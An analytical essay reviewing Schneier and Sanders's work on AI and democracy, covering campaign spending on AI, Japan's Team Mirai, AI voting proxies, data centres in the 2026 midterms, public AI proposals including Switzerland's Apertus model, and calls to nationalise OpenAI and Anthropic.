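Schneier and Sanders expected the first milestone soon and deliberately defined it strictly. They knew that people would use AI to help write most things, so they counted only a comment that a government accepted as the AI's own view. The New York Times had already printed a letter under ChatGPT's name, but this did not count because a newspaper is not a governing body. Events since then have been closer to the outcome they called trivial, in which people use AI to help write their own comments, because people who send machine-written text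 to officials have little reason to credit the machine.

The score for political messaging depends on Schneier and Sanders's own reading of the research. In November 2025, they wrote that AI can produce written political messages "about as well as humans" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If a chatbot's messages beat a consultant's in a private poll, neither the consultant nor the campaign is likely to announce it. Schneier and Sanders admitted this in the original essay, and the same difficulty applies to donations and coordinated lobbying. Half of their milestones therefore do poorly on their own requirement that people be able to see when a milestone has been reached.

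Some pollsters also replace the human respondents with AI. For *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-Based Political Issue Polling* (2023), Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier asked ChatGPT to answer policy questions as a person of a given age, race, sex and political leaning would, and compared the answers with a large survey of real Americans. The simulated answers were close to the real ones on abortion bans and the Supreme Court, and reproduced the gap between liberals and conservatives well. They were less accurate on differences between demographic groups, and were wrong on American involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began after the model's training data ended. This is a serious limit for campaigns, which have the least need for polls on questions where opinion has long been settled.

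### What campaigns pay for

In September 2026 Schneier and Sanders examined itemised federal reports of campaign spending back to 2020 for *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI*. They found that 523 candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors a total of at least $17m.

Very little of the money went to the best-known AI companies. At least 80 federal campaigns and committees had reported paying OpenAI since 2024, but they paid only about $50,000 in total, an average of about $625 each. The Republican National Committee was the largest buyer, at nearly $10,000. Most of the payments were for office expenses, staff subscriptions to ChatGPT or research tools. Anthropic went from almost no political customers to at least 65 in 2026. Nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans paid it, although its largest political customer was the Republican senator Tom Cotton. Only about 12% of the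 campaigns that used either company reported paying both.

Text messaging accounts for far more. AmplifAI, which automates campaign texts, took in $4.7m in the 2022 election cycle, and its rival Prompt.io took in more than $500,000. Together they received about 30% of the $17m before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Texting's full share must be higher, since both companies also had customers in other years. The $17m total is therefore a poor measure of the spread of modern generative AI. A better sign of growth comes from California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Washington, where Schneier and Sanders counted only vendors they could confidently identify as selling generative AI. They found just $92,000 in spending since 2022, but candidates and committees had already reported about ten times as much in 2026 as in all of 2024.

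Reported payments for deepfake tools were tiny: six federal candidates or committees reported about $1,400 for ElevenLabs, which generates voices, and five reported about $1,600 for the image generator Midjourney. Yet the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 ads with AI-generated media in the same election cycle, backed by at least $80m in ad spending. The $80m is spending on the ads, not on the AI, and an expensive ad can contain just one cheap synthetic image. But the number of ads shows that most of their makers do not appear in the disclosures as AI customers.

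Schneier and Sanders give several reasons why spending reports understate campaigns' use of AI. A campaign has to report what it pays a consultant or media firm, but the firm does not have to itemise what it spends on software. Outside groups also hire these firms. They think most campaign use of AI happens at such firms. Candidates also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a September 2025 Pew survey, more than 70% of Americans said they would think less of a candidate who used AI to help write a speech. AI subscriptions also cost so little that spending is a poor measure of use.

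The records cast doubt on one of the pair's later forecasts. In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, published in October 2025, they expected one party to dominate the use of AI in 2026, and thought the Republicans were better placed to do so. OpenAI's political customers lean slightly Republican, while Anthropic's lean clearly Democratic. Daisychain, which sells AI-powered texting to Democrats, took in about $300,000 in the 2026 cycle, up from $50,000 in 2024. Neither party dominates the disclosed purchases, though these do not capture the White House's AI-generated memes.

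### Team Mirai and broad listening

Nearly everything American campaigns buy helps them send messages. In *How Candidates Could Use AI for Good*, Schneier and Sanders complain that campaigns are repeating the web advertising of 30 years ago with newer software. They prefer broad listening, in which AI collects and summarises detailed views from many citizens, so that politicians learn more than they would from a poll.

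Their main example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an obscure independent. An AI avatar of Anno answered 8,600 questions from voters, and he came fifth of 56 candidates. The party now has AI ask the questions instead. A voter looks up a bill on the party's website, and a chatbot interviews them about it at length. The party then publishes a synthesis of what people said. By August 2026 voters had exchanged more than 300,000 messages in 16,000 interviews, or about 19 messages per interview.

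Schneier and Sanders think people take part because they can see Team Mirai listening. Its members have cited interviews in legislative committees, and the party has amended its platform in response to users. It calls itself a "utility party" and makes its software open-source, so its rivals can use it too. The party holds 12 of the 713 seats in the Diet, Japan's two-house parliament.

The case is promising, but it does not yet show that broad listening wins votes or changes laws. People whose interviews about a bill run to 19 messages are probably more interested in politics than most, and perhaps more sympathetic to the party, so their views may differ from the public's. Voters may also have backed Team Mirai for its novelty or its candidates. The authors do not name a law that an interview changed, and with 12 seats the party could rarely change one alone. A useful test would compare the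 interviews on a bill with a representative survey on the same bill, and then follow what the party's legislators did where the two disagreed.

*How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy* recounts that a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised in 2024 to let an AI make every decision, and came fourth with 3% of the vote. This result is hard to compare with the one in Japan. Japan fills many of its seats by proportional representation, so a small party can win some with a few per cent of the vote, while a city has only one mayor. The two results are therefore weak evidence that voters like AI that gathers their views and dislike AI that governs, though that may be true.

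### An AI that votes for you

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an excerpt from the book, proposes a more radical idea, giving the AI to the voter. It starts from a weakness of representative government, which is that citizens send their representatives very little information, often just one vote every few years, and the winner guesses the rest. An AI proxy would learn a citizen's views from past votes and conversations. When a new ballot question came up, it would work out the citizen's likely answer and ask the citizen only if it was unsure.

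At first the proxy would only advise, much as voting guides do now. Later it might cast the vote. Proxies could then answer hundreds of ballot questions at any time of year, choosing from a long menu of options instead of just yes or no. In the most distant scenario, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws as a legislature, and some might speak for children, animals or future generations. Schneier and Sanders think most of this is too far off to predict clearly.

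Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that a proxy might misread its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To reduce misreading, they suggest that the proxy make a guess, check it with the citizen and learn how often it needs to ask. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but it would do less about a supplier's bias. Even a slight bias could move millions of votes in the same direction, and users might never notice.

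Schneier and Sanders say the most foundational objection is that people would lose the habit of democracy. Eubanks, reviewing the book, likewise argued that proxies would skip the debates in which people form their views. Worse, Schneier and Sanders write, people might start to believe the machine's account of what they think. Schneier similarly wrote in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat that an AI that votes would greatly increase participation and further disengage people from understanding politics.

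Schneier and Sanders would correct a proxy's misreadings by asking the citizen more often, but this does not solve the problem, because it only makes the proxy a better record of existing opinions. The simulated poll's failure on Ukraine also suggests that a proxy would have the least information when an issue was new. Schneier and Sanders allow that society may end up letting AI help people deliberate "but nothing more". That limited role is more defensible, and it is close to what Team Mirai already does.

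### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI had also become a campaign issue. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) predicted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it would be a key issue for voters in November. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 directing the government to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier thought the order exposed a populist movement siding with a wealthy industry. They also noted that people of both parties were fighting data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI, in states from Maryland to Arizona. That opposition was still local, but they thought it could become national and divide Trump's coalition. They urged politicians to widen the argument to jobs, monopoly power and the damage to journalism and education.

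For months the polls gave them little support. In May, 1% of likely voters in contested districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1% named AI the country's biggest issue and 4% placed it first or second. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July what they most wanted candidates to talk about, AI was not among the answers given by at least 4%. The issue didn't obviously favour the Democrats either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI.

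The Democrats then won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which data centres were a prominent issue. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140m on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5m from the AI industry, with ads that called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

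The issue's effect on votes is harder to measure. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. That figure means little without the share among Republicans who kept their seats, and Republicans in Congress support data centres on average. Republicans were also losing for other reasons. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) indicated that inflation and people's own finances were central to the result.

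The best evidence comes from another part of the same exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic. Most Republican voters also opposed having one nearby but still predominantly voted Republican, so the split in Trump's coalition that Sanders and Schneier had thought possible was limited at best.

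The spring polls and the exit polls can easily be reconciled. A voter who has to name one issue will say the cost of living, and may well be thinking of the electricity bill, but may also call data centres a major factor when asked about them directly. Advertising between the two sets of polls probably also raised the share of voters who called data centres a major factor.

The March forecast was therefore right that the local fight over data centres would become a national one, but less right about AI more broadly. Candidates mostly attacked data centres over bills, water and tax breaks, a narrower campaign than Sanders and Schneier had asked for. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), they argue that the Democrats won without a compelling plan for AI. They cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, yet voters were still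 divided after the election over which party would control the technology better.

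## Public AI as an alternative to corporate AI

Schneier and Sanders have advocated public AI since April 2023, when they and the political scientist Henry Farrell called for a government AI that every citizen could use. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (Schneier, Farrell and Sanders, 2023), they compared it to a public option in health care, an insurance plan that a government offers alongside private ones. They wrote mainly about civic uses, such as explaining a policy, helping people comment on a regulation or running an online town meeting. They thought government laboratories, universities and nonprofits had the expertise to oversee the work, and that states and cities could start small with existing models.

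Two months later, in Foreign Policy, Schneier and Sanders widened the proposal to general-purpose models. In the essay, which appears on Schneier on Security as *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, they asked for a programme that the US government would fund and direct, with technical experts working inside federal agencies. The government would control the models but would not have to own the chip factories, the cloud data centres or the products that others built with the models.

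They ruled out several alternatives similar to public AI. If the government bought or licensed a company's model, the public would learn little about how the company had trained it and could not change the training. They rejected nonprofit models because donors and directors can change their minds, as OpenAI's did. They excluded models that companies give away for the same reasons. Anyone may be able to download such a model, but the company chose the training data and can stop releasing new versions.

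Schneier has defined public AI less strictly elsewhere. *Policy 101*, a primer he wrote with Hubbard and Nazir, published by Harvard's Allen Lab, counts nonprofits among the providers of public AI and extends the term beyond models to public computing and data. This broader definition makes it easier to call an existing project public AI, but it drops the political oversight that the 2023 essay treated as essential.

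### How a public model would change the market

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) describe the mechanism in most detail in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*. They propose a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, modelled on the agency that runs public health insurance. It would train and maintain foundation models (large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks) and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable price. Researchers, small businesses and even the largest companies could build on them. The agency might run a basic chatbot itself, but would leave specialised products to private firms.

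A company that charged more, performed worse or behaved less ethically than a public AI model would risk losing customers to it, so the public model would set a minimum standard for the market. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier described the aim as "not to replace corporate AI but to serve as a counterbalance".

The agency would also bring into politics some decisions that companies now make in private. Officials would decide whether to train on copyrighted work, how to ration access when demand exceeded computing capacity, and on what terms police forces and hospitals could use the models. Sanders and colleagues see this as a check on concentrated power, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing in 2024. They fear a repeat of ride-hailing, where investors subsidised Uber and Lyft until they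 had squeezed out competitors and could raise prices.

Price competition may be the least useful part of this plan. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026 that open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind the best, so a cheap alternative exists without any public agency. A public model would have to compete on how its makers trained it, but most customers never see that, and a company that trains on pirated books can keep its customers if its model works better.

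Schneier and Sanders's cost estimates date from early in the AI boom. In 2023 they expected one training run of a leading model to cost between $100m and several hundred million dollars. In 2024 they and Eisen suggested an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had a budget of $1.65bn a year and 3,400 staff, when OpenAI had fewer than 800. By March 2026 they were describing corporate laboratories that invest billions of dollars a year, so an agency of that size would probably trail those laboratories. They had accepted this possibility in 2023, when they wrote that wider access would be worth it even if public AI turned out to be worse and slower to improve.

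A government could also bias its model toward its own politics. Sanders and colleagues respond that a technology people rely on every day cannot change with each administration, and that only institutions acting in good faith should control it. This describes a good outcome but not how to get it. Schneier and Sanders argue more convincingly in *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from the book, that citizens have more say over a democratic government than over a corporation. They also want private AI to continue, so people who distrusted the public model could use another.

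Neither point deals with their own warning that a leader could change the conduct of a whole civil service by rewriting a model's instructions. An agency that supplied every department with the same model would make this easier. Neither text includes a specific safeguard, such as fixed terms for the agency's directors or a duty to publish every change to the instructions.

### Apertus

Schneier and Sanders's main evidence that governments can build such models is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not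 in English. They released the models, training code and data-preparation scripts under permissive licences that allow commercial use.

The team used only openly available data and respected website owners' wishes. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they also removed its pages from older copies of the web. To stop the model from memorising text, they used the Goldfish objective, a training method that leaves some tokens of each passage out of the learning process. They tested the model on 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg books, and it reproduced only 22 largely intact. All 22 came from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with different line breaks, so the method left out different tokens in each copy, and the model could still learn the full text from the copies combined.

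The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million processor hours on Alps, an existing public supercomputer. At $3 an hour, that would cost $18m, far less than the figures Schneier and Sanders gave in 2023. This excludes salaries and failed runs. The researchers estimate that the computing used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, all from hydropower.

In March 2026 Schneier and Sanders wrote that Apertus was more than adequate for the vast majority of uses and roughly a year or two behind the major corporate models. The builders' results suggest the gap was larger. The table gives percentage scores from their technical report for the model versions trained to follow users' instructions.

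| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 36.3 | 60.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |

Meta released the small Llama model in July 2024, more than a year before Apertus, but it still beats the large Apertus on everything in the table except questions about Switzerland. Neither Llama was among the leading commercial models by March 2026. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rival models had received extra reinforcement learning, which improves performance in maths and programming. Apertus was better than the larger Llama at translating between German and Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages.

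The Swiss AI Initiative has since announced version 1.5 on its *Apertus* site. The new version accepts more than text, handles longer documents and adds the step-by-step reasoning that the first version lacked. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but found that weaknesses on key tasks still made Apertus less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one automated system can account for many of them. A clearer example of use is the canton of Ticino, where an adapted version provides in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*.

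Weak demand also deprives developers of feedback. Schneier, Farrell and Sanders wrote in 2023 that responses from real people had made chatbots far more useful, and that a public project would find such responses hard to collect. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a private company, will share with the Apertus team feedback that users of its AI assistant, Lumo, volunteer.

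The Swiss public has had little say in how Apertus behaves. For controversial subjects, the researchers wrote a charter of 11 principles and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. Among people with an opinion, an average of 97% agreed, which is unsurprising for principles such as preventing harm and giving clear answers. The researchers then used Qwen3-32B, a corporate model made by Alibaba, to score possible answers against the charter. Schneier and Sanders had described Alibaba in 2023 as widely seen as an extension of the Chinese state. The Swiss team plans to open the charter to wider participation.

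Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a usable, unusually transparent model cheaply. It does not yet show that such a model changes the market, and Schneier and Sanders name no company that has changed its prices or practices in response. Its openness offers some protection against political interference because outsiders can compare one version with the next, but they would not see private instructions that an agency might add when running the model.

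### Public AI and sovereign AI

The Swiss developers call Apertus a model "for Sovereign AI", a term that Schneier and Sanders distinguish from public AI. Sovereign AI means investing in domestic AI infrastructure, which private or even foreign companies may still own and control. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), on Schneier on Security, they asked who would benefit from Canada's plan to spend C$2bn over five years on its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. OpenAI was lobbying Canadian officials and promoting its OpenAI for Countries programme, which it says it coordinates with the US government. Schneier and Sanders objected that an American company would still be subject to American law if it moved its data centres to Canada. They wanted Canada to fund an open model that its universities and public agencies would build and run.

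Other commentators on Canada's plans set a more limited goal. An article in Policy Options (2026) argued that Canada should make sure it can audit and leave its suppliers, rather than build everything from chips to models alone. Lowey (2026), in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, reported that experts consider C$2.3bn too little to make much difference to the infrastructure Canada owns. Research Money's *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada* quotes Schneier himself as saying that only China could conceivably build the whole range of technology on its own.

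Public AI is more affordable because a public model can run on other people's machines. An open model would also make it easier for a government to change cloud providers, as Policy Options recommends. Schneier and Sanders wrote that data centres need not be public, but a reader of the 2023 essay asked what would happen if a data centre's owner spied on the public model or manipulated it. The essay does not address this risk.

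The Canadian essay raises another privacy problem. OpenAI had flagged a user's conversations about gun violence before that user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees wanted to alert the police, but the company waited until after the attack. Schneier and Sanders argue that public AI would let democratic institutions decide how to handle such cases. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked whether a national chatbot would therefore watch every resident, a question the essay does not answer. People could keep their conversations private by running an open model on their own computers, but then nobody could flag the dangerous ones.

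### A tax instead of shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Hale (2026) reported in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares for the public, and the government would get votes and half the seats on each company's board. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) called for going further and argued that executives who predict that AI will devastate livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

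Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, shared the senator's two goals of public influence over AI and a fairer division of its wealth, but wanted to pursue them separately. Taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, would raise the money, and public AI would provide the influence. They argued that a government with a large stake in AI companies would want their share prices to rise. If the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value from $5tn to $10tn, the fund's holding would double too, so its managers would promote chip sales as keenly as any private investor.

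They pointed to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is the world's largest and owns substantial stakes in oil companies. They wrote that these stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener and that the government's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy.

The comparison supports only part of their argument. Norway's fund is usually a small minority shareholder, so its record is weak evidence of what a government could do with half the votes. Norway also taxes oil profits heavily, which gives the state an interest in oil production whether or not it owns shares. A tax on data centres' energy would create a similar interest, because revenue would rise with their power use. The tax would at least encourage companies to save electricity, but it would capture less of the gains from a boom in their share prices. Capturing those gains was one of Bernie Sanders's main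 aims.

### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

In the same June essay, Sanders and Schneier wrote that they did not intend public AI to eliminate or seize corporate AI. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning these two leading AI companies into government agencies if they failed financially. Schneier and Sanders doubted that either company would be profitable for long, since new models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones.

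Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional supervision, while local or regional utilities would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The laboratories would use only properly licensed data and stop trying to build artificial general intelligence that supplants people.

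The two essays are narrowly compatible, because the state would step in only after the companies had failed, and other private laboratories could continue. But the aim has changed since the original proposal, in which a public option would compete with private companies and put pressure on them. A government that ran OpenAI and Anthropic would be one of the most powerful AI developers in the world, and Schneier and Sanders now suggest that private, for-profit development may be the wrong model altogether.

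The new proposal also fits poorly with their praise for Apertus. If a cheap model a year or two behind the frontier is good enough for most uses, the public has less reason to rescue two frontier companies. If free models are only months behind, the government could adapt one of those instead. Schneier and Sanders reply that the companies employ remarkably talented people, but they accept that some would leave when their pay fell. They do not estimate what it would cost to take over the companies or run them, though they note that Congress already manages $200bn of research and development.

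Political interference would be a greater danger here than with a small public model, because an administration could gain influence over two of the world's most widely used AI services. Schneier and Sanders rely on congressional oversight to prevent this. Neither company had collapsed by early December 2026, and Anthropic had updated its filing for a stock market listing in November.

### The November platform

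After the midterms, Schneier and Sanders set out a platform for Democrats to adopt before the 2028 presidential campaign and begin turning into law in January 2027. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* proposes reining in the largest technology companies, developing AI that serves the whole public, and letting people decide where AI is used. Public AI fits best under the second point, because they have presented it since 2024 as a way to guarantee universal access. The third reflects their concern about companies that use AI to exploit workers and consumers.

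The first plank starts with data centres, where Schneier and Sanders would extend a Massachusetts policy that protects host communities from pollution and higher electricity prices. Developers would have to match their power use with new clean energy and install storage to ease the strain on the grid. States that receive federal energy and economic grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers that include a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour. To show why the terms should be enforceable, Schneier and Sanders cite a British developer that secured more than £200m in public guarantees and then backtracked on its promise to use renewable energy.

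Public AI is more likely to begin in the states, as Schneier, Farrell and Sanders recommended in 2023, because Trump can veto federal legislation until January 2029. But a state that needed a new data centre for its models would face the same local opposition as a company, because public ownership would not reduce the centre's demand for power or water. The Swiss team avoided this problem by using an existing supercomputer, but a service for millions of Americans would probably need far more computing. Schneier and Sanders suggest limiting training runs and having local or regional bodies own the computers. They do not say what a public agency should do if a town refuses to host the computers.
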